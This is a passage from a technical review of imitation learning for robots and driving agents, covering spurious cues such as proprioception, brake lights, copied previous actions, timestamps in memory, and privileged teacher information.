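In one worked example, an agent in a three-state task with a discount factor of 0.9 can achieve a value of at most 4.263. If the encoder returns a random state 10% of the time, the best achievable value falls to 3.992, a recognition regret of 0.271. If the decision policy also picks a random action 10% of the time, the value falls to 3.680, which adds a decision regret of 0.312.

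When the test environment differs from the training environment, retraining only the decision policy there gives an estimate of how much value the old features still allow, and retraining the encoder as well shows roughly how much more was possible.

Hüyük and colleagues applied this method to small mazes in which an agent must pick up a key and open a locked door. The door can be in one of three places. During training, the color of the key and door revealed which place it was, while in the test mazes both were always gray. They trained one agent on the full image, one with the colors hidden and one with the door hidden. Regrets are on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1:

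| What the agent received | Regret in training | Loss in gray mazes | Part due to recognition | Part due to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.002 | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Everything but the colors | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Everything but the door | 0.070 | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |

The agent with the full image lost nearly all its performance in the gray mazes, while the agent without colors lost none. The full image always showed the door's location, and retraining only the decision policy recovered most of the loss. The features therefore still contained much of what the agent needed, but they also varied with color, so gray doors produced features that the decision policy had not been trained on. Hüyük and colleagues call these features *over-specific*. The agent that could not see the door relied on color alone, and its features were *under-specific* because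 they lacked information that any decision policy would need.

The split between the two parts varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of almost 0.4 for the agent that received everything. The method also requires training in the new environment, so researchers can use it to explain a failure but not to predict one.

### Robots that know where their own hand is

Relevant inputs can also mislead. Robots that learn from demonstrations usually receive camera images and a readout of their own body, such as hand position or joint angles. This readout, called *proprioception*, is compact and accurate. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares policies with and without it.

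The researchers fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot policy, on a deliberately narrow set of demonstrations by human operators. In the pick-and-place tasks, for example, the table was always 80 cm high and the objects stayed within a small area. Under these conditions the readout made almost no difference, and the policies with and without it succeeded every time at all three pick-and-place tasks. When the table was 72 or 90 cm high, the average success rate was 0% with the readout and 85% without it. When the target objects or the robot's arms were moved sideways by 5 to 15 cm, the average was 6% with the readout and 64% without it.

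With a table of fixed height, a policy can learn to close the gripper when the hand reaches a certain height above the floor. This rule fits every demonstration and fails as soon as the table moves. One task, putting a pen into a holder, shows that the readout was responsible. Each entry gives the number of successes in 30 trials:

| Treatment of the readout | Table at 80 cm | Table at 72 cm | Table at 90 cm |
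|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Included, but corrected by hand for the new table height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Included, with random errors of up to 5 cm in height | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Removed | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Removed, with two wide-angle cameras on the wrist | 30 | 30 | 29 |

Correcting one number restored perfect performance, so the policy could do everything else that the task required.

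Removing the readout worked only if the policy output its actions as movements relative to the hand's current position. With absolute positions or joint angles as actions, even policies without the readout scored 0% at new heights and positions, although they still succeeded every time at the original table. Changes in joint angles fail because the same change moves the hand differently depending on the arm's current pose, which the policy no longer receives.

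The cameras also had to show everything relevant to the task. Without a wrist camera, the success rate on the pen task was 22% at new heights and 13% at new horizontal positions. With two wide-angle wrist cameras, it rose to 98% and 58%. A wrist camera moves with the hand, so an object near the hand looks the same at any table height.

An overhead camera lacks this advantage, and removing it brought both figures to 100%. In a harder test with the table at 100 cm, the policy failed every time with the overhead camera and succeeded every time without it. Extra wrist cameras helped but the overhead camera hurt, so the number of cameras matters less than whether their images stay familiar when the scene changes.

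The obvious alternative is to collect more varied demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues collected 30 demonstrations at each height from 75 to 84 cm, and a policy with the readout still succeeded only 12% of the time at 72 and 90 cm. Both test heights lie outside the training range, so the result gives little evidence of how the policy would do within it.

Removing proprioception has drawbacks too. Zhao and colleagues warn that a policy without it can be sensitive to the background and may need more training after the robot moves to another place. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tested two large robot policies, π0.5 and GR00T, under camera failures. When the scene camera went black, removing proprioception lowered π0.5's success rate from 23.3% to 12.7% and GR00T's from 44.7% to 32.7%. When the wrist camera went black, removing it lowered their success rates from 21.3% and 8.0% to 0%. Proprioception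 helped much less when a camera froze on an old image. A designer could therefore reasonably remove proprioception if table heights will vary, but keep it if cameras are likely to fail.

Changing how proprioception is encoded is an intermediate option. *When Absolute State Fails* (2026) describes the literature as unclear about the benefits of proprioception and compares several ways of encoding it. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier work finding that absolute positions are fragile when the robot's frame of reference changes and that positions measured relative to the start of an episode can hold up better.

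### Why training favors the simpler input

A policy with both a camera and a proprioceptive readout could learn to use each where it is most reliable, but it often doesn't. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains why. In its simulated tasks, policies with vision and proprioception performed 15.8% worse than policies with vision alone.

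One experiment tested when the harm occurs by letting a policy with both vision and the arm's readout take over from a vision-only policy for ten time steps of an assembly task. The switch made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but it clearly hurt performance when the arm had to locate the next target, because the readout contains no information about objects.

Their explanation is that a network learns from its remaining error. Each training step changes the image-processing part of the network in proportion to the difference between the predicted and demonstrated actions. As a gripper closes, the readout changes clearly while the image changes by a few pixels, so the network first learns to predict actions from the readout. If that alone reduces the error to a tenth, the updates to the image-processing part also shrink to about a tenth. The network then learns little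 about the images, although it would need them for new object positions.

The remedy by Lu and colleagues changes only the training. An algorithm uses the robot's movements to estimate the probability that each moment is a transition between movements, when the robot has to find something, and reduces updates to the part of the network that processes proprioception when a transition is likely. Policies trained this way outperformed vision-only policies, so proprioception was useful but ordinary training made poor use of it.

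### The brake light

Zhao's robots failed when something in the room moved, but a policy can also be misled when nothing in the environment has changed. The clearest cases come from *behavioral cloning*, in which a learner trains on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's action from each observation.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with two driving policies. One receives the view through the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both learn to predict the recorded actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on.

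Suppose a driver brakes for pedestrians on 10% of time steps, in stretches of 20, so there is one stretch of braking in every 200 steps. The rule "brake if the brake light is on" predicts the wrong action only on the first step of the stretch and the first step after it, so it is right 99% of the time. A policy that follows this rule on the road never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking. A policy that looks for pedestrians and misjudges a random 3% of steps would predict the driver's actions less accurately but drive far better.

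De Haan and colleagues use a causal diagram to explain the failure. The previous observation and action influence every part of the current observation, including the pedestrian's position and the light. Only some of those parts, such as the pedestrian's position, influence the expert's action. The light doesn't, but it is correlated with braking in the recordings because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. They call this common influence a confounder. *Causal confusion* occurs when a cloned policy fails because it relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

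The distinction matters only once the policy is driving, because its own past actions then determine the light, and the light no longer relates to pedestrians as it did in the expert's recordings. If somebody switched the light on by hand, the expert would ignore it, but would still brake for a pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a model that predicts the expert's response to all such interventions must have identified the true causes of the expert's actions.

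Standard statistical tests on the recordings can't identify which inputs cause the expert's actions here. De Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gives about the expert's action in MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must build up momentum to climb a hill. The two true causes gave 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the previous action, which isn't a cause, gave 0.65. Once the past is known, each gave less than 0.03 bits, because the car's current state follows almost completely from its previous state and action. A test for information beyond the past would therefore rule out all three, including the true causes.

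### Adding the previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on five tasks: MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning and recorded its behavior. One group of cloned policies received the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small number in a corner of the image.

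In MountainCar and Hopper, the comparison group received a random number in place of the extra input, so both groups had the same number of inputs and any difference came from what the extra input contained. In the Atari games, the comparison group received the ordinary images.

All policies learned to predict held-back recordings of the expert almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the reward of policies that did not receive the previous action as input approached the expert's, while policies that did receive it needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward or never reached it. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the *validation loss*, the prediction error on held-back recordings, and the reward in actual play, so choosing the policy with the lower validation loss would have meant choosing the worse player. De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in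 driving policies that receive their car's past positions.

### Training over masks and then intervening

If the trouble is that a policy relies on the wrong inputs, one could train a policy for every subset of the inputs and see which works. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets. MountainCar with the previous action has 3 inputs and 8 subsets, but Hopper has 14 inputs and 16,384 subsets. De Haan and colleagues avoid training thousands of policies in the following way:

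1. If the observations are images, they first train a network that compresses each image to 30 or 50 numbers and encourages each number to stand for a separate feature of the scene.
2. They train a single policy network on the recordings. For each training example, a random mask hides some of the inputs, and the network receives the mask as well. The result is one network that can imitate the expert with any subset.
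3. They run this network in the environment with one mask at a time and record the total reward of each episode.
4. After each episode, a linear regression estimates how much each input adds to or subtracts from the reward. The method then favors masks that include the helpful inputs.
5. The final policy uses the mask with the highest estimate.

The regression needs only one weight per input, so the method doesn't have to try every subset of inputs, and it needs only the total reward of an episode, not a reward at every step. In a second version, the expert says what to do in the situations where differently masked policies disagree most.

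In MountainCar and Hopper, the version that runs policies took tens of episodes to find the true causes and come close to the reward of policies without the misleading input. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched the reward of policies trained on the same compressed images without the previous action. In Enduro, it clearly outperformed the confused policies. Compression lowered performance somewhat. Asking the expert worked in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games.

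The method depends on inputs that can be separated, because no mask can hide the previous action if every input contains some of it. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three MountainCar inputs with a random rotation, the final reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

De Haan and colleagues also tried GAIL, an alternative to cloning that runs the learner in the environment and trains it until its behavior is hard to tell from the expert's. On Hopper, adding the previous action made no significant difference to GAIL. The learner trains on the consequences of its own actions, so a policy that just repeats its previous action is penalized. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes, while the masking method needed tens.

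### Confusion or feedback?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that cloned policies often fail when they receive previous actions, but they reject the causal explanation. They argue that a confounder would have to be hidden from the learner, but the learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe everything that influenced the expert. Cloning would therefore recover the expert's behavior, given unlimited data that cover every situation and a policy flexible enough to represent the expert.

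The brake light example supports this argument. The light predicts braking 99% of the time, but the pedestrian predicts it perfectly, and the recordings include moments when the two cues differ. With enough recordings, a flexible learner would do better by using the pedestrian.

Spencer and colleagues attribute the failure to a feedback loop instead. Let ε be the chance of a wrong action per step in situations the expert visits, and T the number of steps. A single mistake can take the policy into situations missing from the recordings, where it may keep making mistakes until the end. The expected number of errors can therefore reach T²ε instead of Tε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is up to 10 errors instead of 0.1. Previous actions are especially risky inputs because a wrong action directly becomes part of the policy's next input.

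The number of extra errors depends on how much more often the learner reaches some situations than the expert does. Spencer and colleagues define C as the largest ratio between how often the learner and the expert visit a situation, and show that the number of errors is at most about TCε. In the brake light example, the expert faces a pedestrian with the light off in 1 of 200 steps. The policy that never brakes faces that situation in 20 of 200 steps, so C is 20. It makes 2 errors per 200 steps on the recordings and 20 on the road, within the bound of 40.

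This leads to three levels of difficulty:

- If the learner can represent the expert exactly, ordinary cloning with enough data suffices.
- If it can't, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally, the recordings contain the needed corrections and the learner can be trained to give them more weight.
- If the expert never visits some situations that the learner gets into, the learner has to ask the expert what to do there.

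For the middle level, Spencer and colleagues propose running the learner in a simulator, estimating how many times more often it visits each situation than the expert does, and weighting the recordings by that ratio. The moment when a pedestrian appears and the light is still off would then count 20 times as much. Copying the light would have an error rate of 10% instead of 1%, so training would strongly favor using the pedestrian. Unlike the masking method, this keeps every input and changes how the training data is weighted. They prove that errors then grow only in proportion to T, provided that the estimated ratios are accurate.

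Spencer and colleagues had little opportunity to show a benefit, because plain cloning already came close to the expert on most standard benchmarks. They also gave cloned policies the previous action, using 25 recorded expert episodes per task:

| Task | Expert | Cloning | Cloning with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
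| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |

The extra input did no harm in MountainCar, one of the tasks in which de Haan and colleagues had found a failure. Spencer and colleagues attribute such failures to weaker optimization and unsuitable networks. In Ant and Walker2d, the average was lower with the previous action, but the standard deviations were 1,968 and 1,491, so the evidence of harm is weak. The comparison does not include Hopper or the Atari games.

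Both accounts predict low error on recordings and poor performance in use, and under both, hidden influences on the expert would cause failures that no amount of data could fix. They differ on whether more data and a better fit would be enough when nothing is hidden. The MountainCar result supports Spencer and colleagues, as does the finding by de Haan and colleagues that some confused policies caught up when they had many more demonstrations. In practice, though, data are limited and networks are imperfect. Whichever explanation is right, an engineer who finds that an added input lowers both validation loss and reward can remove the input, reweight the data or collect corrections from the expert.

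### When copying is the exact solution

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a setup in which more data would not stop the copying. A large robot policy, the base model, stays frozen, and a small network called the residual head learns to correct it. When the robot is about to fail, a human operator takes over. The residual head trains on the difference between the operator's action and the action that the base model wanted to take:

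target = operator's action − base action.

On the robot, the head's output is added to the base action, so its training target is the operator's action minus the base action. If the base action is also an input, the head can copy it with the sign flipped, which cancels the base model completely. The head must then predict the operator's whole action from the images.

The head's target is the operator's action minus the base action, so its error, output − target, equals (base action + output) − operator's action. A policy that outputs base action + output and imitates the operator directly has the same error. Since the head receives the base action, it can turn any such policy into a correction by subtracting that action. Learning the correction and cloning the operator from scratch are therefore the same problem with the same best solution, whatever the amount of data. In the brake light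 example, by contrast, more data would show that the cue is imperfect.

The remedy is to withhold the base action from the head and give it only the size of the intended movement. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the base model succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a head that received the base action lowered the success rate to 40%, while adding one that didn't raised it to 95%. In many of the failures of the head that received the base action, the gripper hovered over the target and made small adjustments until time ran out. This is one task with few trials, but the difference of 55 percentage points is large.

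The theorem proves less than Guo and colleagues suggest when they call the failure inevitable. Cloning the operator is a reasonable goal, since with unlimited data the best solution would reproduce the operator's actions wherever the operator had taken over. Cloning fails because a small head with a few hours of corrections can't learn a whole skill that the much larger base model has not mastered. More data wouldn't change the head's goal, but it could help the head get closer to it.

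Even without being given the base action, a powerful enough head could work it out and cancel it, because the base model computes that action largely from the same images and robot readout that the head receives. A small head could copy the base action if given it, but it can't reproduce a large model's calculation, so the easiest thing for it to learn is a small correction.

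## Longer histories of observations

De Haan and colleagues deliberately gave their cloned policies the previous action as an input. Designers who give a policy past observations often add the same information by accident, because past observations reveal past actions. For example, three successive positions of a car are enough to tell whether it was braking.

Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Their policies cloned the game's own navigation system from 2.5 million frames. Each policy received the view through the windshield and an overhead picture of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the overhead picture also showed the path the car had just taken. They tested each policy ten times at each of eight new locations, and the game's navigation system took over whenever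 the car got stuck:

| Overhead picture | Shows past path | Prediction error | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

The prediction error, which Wang and colleagues call perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a policy assigned to the expert's action in held-back recordings. In the first pair of rows, adding the path raised the typical probability of the expert's action from 37% to 43%. In actual driving, however, the policy with the path covered little more than half the distance between interventions and collided almost twice as often as the policy without it. Collision counts varied widely between runs, but the second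 pair of rows shows the same pattern. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the first pair as evidence that causal confusion occurs in realistic driving, not only in tasks with a deliberately added cue.

### The copycat problem

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) attributes many such failures to one cue, the expert's previous action. In the *copycat problem*, a cloned policy predicts the next action from the previous ones instead of responding to what it observes. As evidence, the paper measures how well a policy's next action can be predicted from its past actions alone. Policies given a history were more predictable than they should have been, and policies that copied more tended to perform worse.

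Leaving past actions out of the input doesn't prevent a policy from copying them. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that policies commonly learn to recover past actions from the images, and lists six earlier studies in which policies with a history did worse than policies with only the current observation. A policy that does better with a history can still be copying, and might improve more if it copied less.

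Testing on held-out recordings, the usual check for overfitting, does not reveal the problem. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) points out that a copycat policy has low error on both the training data and the held-out recordings. Like the policy that copies the brake light, it is wrong only at the few moments when the expert's action changes.

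### Tasks that need a memory

A designer can avoid copying by removing the history, but some tasks are impossible without one. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, short for Big Picture Policies, built three simulated robot tasks of this kind:

- The robot must put two lemons into a bowl and then press a button. Each lemon becomes invisible when it touches the bowl, so the robot can't count the lemons inside.
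- It must type the password 1112134 on nine buttons that change places in every episode. After a 1, the next digit could be 1, 2 or 3, so remembering only the last digit isn't enough.
- It must type a given four-digit password on three buttons. At least one digit repeats, so the robot has to keep track of its position in the password.

The policies learned from 600 to 900 human demonstrations per task. One policy received only the current observation, and another also received four or five earlier frames at regular intervals. A third, the oracle, received the current observation and the information it would otherwise have to remember, such as the number of buttons pressed so far.

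The policy with past frames did much worse than the oracle, though it did not fail as badly as earlier studies had suggested it would. The oracle also received more than the current observation, so extra information about the past is not harmful in itself. The difficulty is extracting that information from a sequence of images.

### Too few histories in the demonstrations

Sobol Mark and colleagues blame *coverage*, the share of possible histories that the training data include. Suppose each frame has ten variants that affect the network differently. A sequence of five frames then has up to 100,000 variants, and each further frame multiplies this number by ten. Successive frames resemble one another, so the real number is smaller, but it still grows exponentially with length.

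François-Lavet and colleagues found that longer histories need more data even when training and deployment conditions are alike. In behavior cloning, a long memory also prolongs the feedback problem that Spencer and colleagues describe. If a robot misses a grasp and tries again, its policy continues long after the mistake to receive a history unlike those in its training data.

Two experiments by Sobol Mark and colleagues test how far changes in training can make up for poor coverage. In the first, they trained policies on the fixed-password task to predict either 10 or 50 future actions at once, then trained a classifier to identify the number of buttons pressed from each policy's internal features. The classifier did well on expert runs with both policies. On the policies' own runs, its error was 7.2 times as large as on expert runs for the policy that predicted 10 actions, and 2.9 times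 as large for the one that predicted 50.

Predicting only 10 steps also sharply lowered the performance of the policy with past frames but made little difference to the oracle. A policy that predicted 50 steps but carried out only 10 before predicting again still did much better than one trained to predict 10, so the benefit comes from what the network has to learn. Copying the last action predicts the next few steps well, but predicting 50 steps is more likely to require knowing which button comes next.

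The second experiment trained the image encoder to predict the true number of buttons pressed, in addition to the actions. The policy needs to know this number, and the encoder became better at predicting it on held-out expert runs. But on the policy's own runs, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, hardly better than guessing among seven possible counts. The share of digits typed correctly fell from about 56% to 19%.

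Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that coverage is the bottleneck rather than the architecture or the training objective. Their experiment does show that a policy's encoder can learn to predict the count from cues that reveal it in expert runs but not in the robot's own. But the experiment tests only one extra objective, and their result for longer predictions shows that the objective matters too.

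### Keeping only the key frames

Their remedy is to replace the full history with a few *key frames*, pictures of the moments when something relevant happened. A robot adding two spoonfuls of sugar to coffee might miss the spoon once, twice or not at all. These runs have different histories but the same key frames, each showing sugar falling into the cup. The method works as follows:

1. For each task, a designer writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether the robot's hand has just dropped marshmallows into the red bowl.
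2. Once per second, the system sends the current and previous wrist-camera images to Gemini 3 Pro, a vision-language model, which answers the question.
3. The system stores a frame when the answer changes from no to yes, so one long event produces one key frame.
4. The policy receives the current observation and the stored frames.

Gemini takes three to five seconds to answer, so during training the policy doesn't receive key frames from the last three seconds. This teaches it to act with the delay it will face in use.

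Sobol Mark and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot. They compared it with policies that received the current observation, policies that received evenly spaced past frames, and past-token prediction, an earlier method that also trains a policy with past frames to predict its past actions:

| Task | Current observation | Past frames | Past-token prediction | Key frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
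| Find the keys in one of six drawers | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows, then press a button | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swap the mug in a coffee machine | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Unstack three pieces and restack them in order | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

The last row gives the average share of the task completed, because almost no run finished it. On average, key frames scored 53.6% and past-token prediction scored 31.8%.

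Adding past frames lowered performance in two tasks. The drawer task had only two fewer successes in 18 trials, but the robot's behavior in the marshmallow task is stronger evidence of harm. It sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty hand, or went back for more after a successful grasp, as if it were replaying a demonstration.

Past-token prediction helped when past actions revealed how far the task had progressed, as in the mug task. It helped little in the drawer search, where the arm pulls back in the same way after finding an empty drawer as after failing to grasp the keys. Training a policy to remember its past actions can therefore be useful, even though copying them is harmful.

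The comparison favors key frames partly because a person chose the right question for each task. In the mug task, plain past frames also caught up with key frames given enough demonstrations. The main comparison used 200 demonstrations, although Sobol Mark and colleagues had collected 900. Adding demonstrations at first made the policy with past frames worse, possibly because the behavior became more varied before there was enough data to learn from it.

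### A memory that works as a clock

Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, identified one of the misleading cues in a history. They studied a released robot policy whose memory holds 32 timestamped frames, sampled evenly from the whole episode. In one simulated task, the robot must place a cube on a target a given number of times and then press a button. In another, it must swing a cube back and forth a given number of times and then stop.

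The policy with memory succeeded in 47 of 50 episodes of the first task and 44 of 50 of the second. The same kind of policy without memory succeeded in only 18 and 15, so the history helped a lot. Zhang and An then made the robot pause twice for five seconds. Nothing in the scene changed, but successes fell to 16 and 10, about as low as without memory. In nearly all the failures, the robot stopped too early, as if the pause had counted as work. Rolling the wrist back and forth for five seconds reduced successes as much.

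A control experiment shows that the pause itself was harmless. The robot paused exactly as before, but the frames from the pause did not enter its memory and the time stamps did not advance. The number of successful episodes returned to within three of the original.

The policy learned this shortcut because human and scripted demonstrations proceed at a steady pace. In the training data for the two tasks, elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed repetitions with 89% and 80% accuracy. Zhang and An tested whether the policy used the shortcut by multiplying all the time stamps by 1.5 without changing the frames. Successes in the first task fell from 47 to 18, and in every failure the robot stopped too early. When they halved the time stamps, the robot made too many repetitions.

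A policy trained without time stamps still succeeded in only 21 and 14 episodes with pauses, because the pauses filled some of the 32 places in memory with frames in which nothing happened. Adding artificial pauses to the training data did not help either, and it made the policy worse at counting when there was no pause.

Making the memory advance with events did help. Zhang and An replaced every stretch that returned the scene to an earlier state with a single frame. In the second task, when the robot made empty grasps in the air, this raised successes from 13 to 43 without any retraining. Their detector relies on signals from the simulator, such as contact forces, so a real robot would need another way to recognize events. It can also misclassify a real repetition as a pause, since both may leave the scene as it was.

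These results support the idea behind key frames. Among the released policies Zhang and An tested, those that add to their memory only when the robot reaches an intermediate goal were unaffected by pauses, but they counted less accurately when nothing interrupted them.

### Letting the network decide what to remember

Key frames require a vision-language model to watch the robot while it works, and they can still mislead the policy. In *Workspace Models*, Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a policy perfectly timed key frames in both training and use, and it still made mistakes. Small random shifts in the timing during training improved the results, but large shifts made them worse again. Even a history of a few selected frames can therefore be too narrow if the frames always come from exactly the same moments.

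Their own method uses the vision-language model only during training, to mark the parts of past and current images that matter for the task. An encoder learns to compress the whole history into a short summary from which a second network can reconstruct the marked parts. The policy then receives the last few summaries. Over three simulated tasks and one real one, this policy succeeded 91.5% of the time, against 66.8% for a policy with key frames. It took 49 milliseconds to produce an action, compared with about 200 for the key-frame policy and 41 for a policy without a long memory. They built their own version of the key-frame policy, using a smaller vision-language model than Sobol Mark and colleagues did.

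Both methods train an encoder to extract what the policy needs from its history, but reconstructing the number of buttons pressed made the policy much worse, while Dashora and colleagues' method made it better. They reconstruct pieces of images instead of a count, train the encoder separately, and freeze it before the policy learns to act. They did not test which of these differences matters.

Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, used a small network as their policy's memory. The network's weights change slightly at every time step, even while the robot is working, and its size stays the same however long the history is. They compared this policy with GR00T N1.7, a large pretrained robot policy that receives only the current observation, on three assembly tasks. Adding a single past frame to GR00T lowered its score from 57% to 39.5% on assembling a toy car, but raised its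 complete successes from 3 to 8 out of 20 on a circuit-building task.

The new memory benefited from much longer histories. The policy averaged 43.9% over the three tasks when pretrained on sequences of 1,000 time steps (about half a minute), and 71.5% with 8,000 steps (more than four minutes). Another fixed-size memory with a simpler update rule received the same histories but did not improve with length. This is direct evidence that the architecture affects whether a longer history helps.

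### When the current picture is enough

A history can improve the imitation of an expert without improving the robot's work. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldToken*, trained policies with histories of different lengths on 23 simulated kitchen tasks. These are the averages over two training runs:

| Observations in the history | Error in predicting expert actions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
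| 1 | 0.149 | 47.2% |
| 2 | 0.148 | 47.7% |
| 5 | 0.138 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 0.132 | 48.3% |

The error falls with each increase in history length, but success peaks at five observations. The differences in success are small, though success declines from five observations to ten in both training runs.

A long history helped a lot on a task in which the robot sorts three blocks by a fixed sequence of swaps, because the current picture doesn't show which swap comes next. With about 8 seconds of history, the policy succeeded in 28 of 100 episodes, and 24 of those successes needed only one swap. With about 146 seconds, it succeeded in 95.

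This probably overstates what the long history contributes, because Yang and colleagues trained a single policy on long histories and then shortened them in testing. A policy can come to depend on a history that the task doesn't require, and then fail without it. In the kitchen tasks, a policy trained on ten observations succeeded 27.9% of the time when tested with one, while policies trained with one observation succeeded 47.2% of the time.

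### Information, coverage or architecture

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, provide the most systematic test of the competing explanations. They trained almost 200 policies on simulated tasks, with different network designs and histories of up to 80 observations. For each task, they used half the usual number of demonstrations, the usual number and twice that number.

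Longer histories did no harm when the task was lifting an object, whatever the amount of data. They lowered success on two harder tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into position and fitting a square nut onto a peg, when demonstrations were scarce. The loss shrank as the data grew, and for the nut it was no longer statistically significant with twice the usual number of demonstrations. Longer histories raised success on two other tasks, in which the robot had to move a block to the center and later return it to where it came from, although the pushing version needed more demonstrations than the grasping version.

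Network design also mattered. With the best design, plain histories worked in many cases, while a transformer that earlier studies had used as a comparison largely failed. Differences in design may explain some of the disagreement in the literature. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that past frames lowered success in the marshmallow task with 250 demonstrations. Agarwal and colleagues reached a high success rate on their version of the task with 100 demonstrations and a history of 92 observations, though on a different robot.

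In these studies, low error on recorded demonstrations was a poor predictor of success at the task. Agarwal and colleagues found that longer histories lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations of the nut task and the policy's success. Wang and colleagues had found the same in driving, and Yang and colleagues later found it in the kitchen tasks.

They also found that a policy with a long history often remembers correctly but moves badly. When their policies moved the block back at all, they usually put it in the right place. Dashora and colleagues saw the same in a task of lifting an unbalanced bar, where the policies with past frames failed only by moving badly. In their counting task, however, every failure was a memory error. Zhang and An's robots also moved normally but miscounted.

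These results make the information itself an unlikely cause of the harm. Oracles given the relevant facts do well, and longer histories improve performance on tasks that need memory once there is enough data. Poor coverage explains more of the evidence, including why additional demonstrations help and why the harm often appears only in the robot's own runs.

The RoboTTT experiments also show that training on histories with mistakes can help. The researchers collected 100 runs in which a person corrected the robot whenever it went wrong. Training only on the corrections improved the policies' scores by 9% on average. Keeping the robot's mistakes in the history, while still imitating only the corrections, improved the scores of the two policies with long memories by 33%.

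But more data alone may not be enough. Dashora and colleagues trained a simple agent to reach one of two points after being told only once which to choose. Its success rate fell as episodes grew longer, and the rate seemed to level off even as they added demonstrations. Zhang and An's artificial pauses extended the data to cover the situation in which the robot failed, but it still miscounted.

Architecture and training determine how much coverage a policy needs, and which cues it picks up when coverage is poor. Agarwal and colleagues improved their policies without extra data by varying the length of the history during training. When data was scarce, this made policies with long histories perform as well as the best policies with short ones.

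Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing an image encoder trained on short histories often helps a policy that uses long ones. Sobol Mark and colleagues found the opposite on the fixed-password task, where freezing lowered the share of correct digits from 55.5% to 43.5%. Freezing stops the encoder from picking up new misleading cues from past frames, but also from learning to extract new useful information. Its effect may therefore depend on whether the task needs details from past frames that acting on the current observation does not require.

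## Information that is present only during training

In the memory experiments, the oracle policies received facts such as the number of buttons pressed so far, which the other policies had to work out from images. A deployed robot has no source for such facts, but a simulator can supply them during training. Information available during training but not after deployment is called *privileged information*. Because the finished policy never receives it, privileged information can change the losses from learning but not the achievable value.

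Designers use privileged information in two main ways. One is to train a teacher on the full state, then train a student that receives only ordinary observations to imitate it. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of related methods for language models, describe a driving system called Learning by Cheating. Its teacher learns to drive from the exact layout of the scene, and its student learns to do the same from a camera. The other design is the *asymmetric actor-critic*, in which only the critic receives the extra information. The critic only estimates values during training, so the finished policy does not need that information.

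### What a student learns from a better-informed teacher

Learning by Cheating works because the student's camera image shows the information that the teacher received directly. Imitation goes wrong when the teacher acts on something that the student cannot observe or infer.

In the parcel robot example, the addressee is behind door A in 60% of cases. A teacher that receives the addressee's position always chooses the correct door. The student cannot tell the cases apart, so it sees the teacher choose A 60% of the time and B 40%. If it reproduces these proportions, it succeeds in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of deliveries. A robot with no teacher that always chose A would succeed in 60%.

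Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove the general rule. Let H be what the student has observed and U the teacher's extra information. The teacher chooses actions with probabilities q_U, the student with probabilities π, and q̄ is the average of q_U over the values of U that are possible given H. The student trains to minimize the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another that is zero only if they are equal. Then

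E[KL(q_U ‖ π)] = E[KL(q_U ‖ q̄)] + E[KL(q̄ ‖ π)].

The student appears only in the last term, so the best it can do is match the teacher's average, q̄. The first term measures how much the teacher's actions reveal about U, and neither more data nor a larger network can reduce it.

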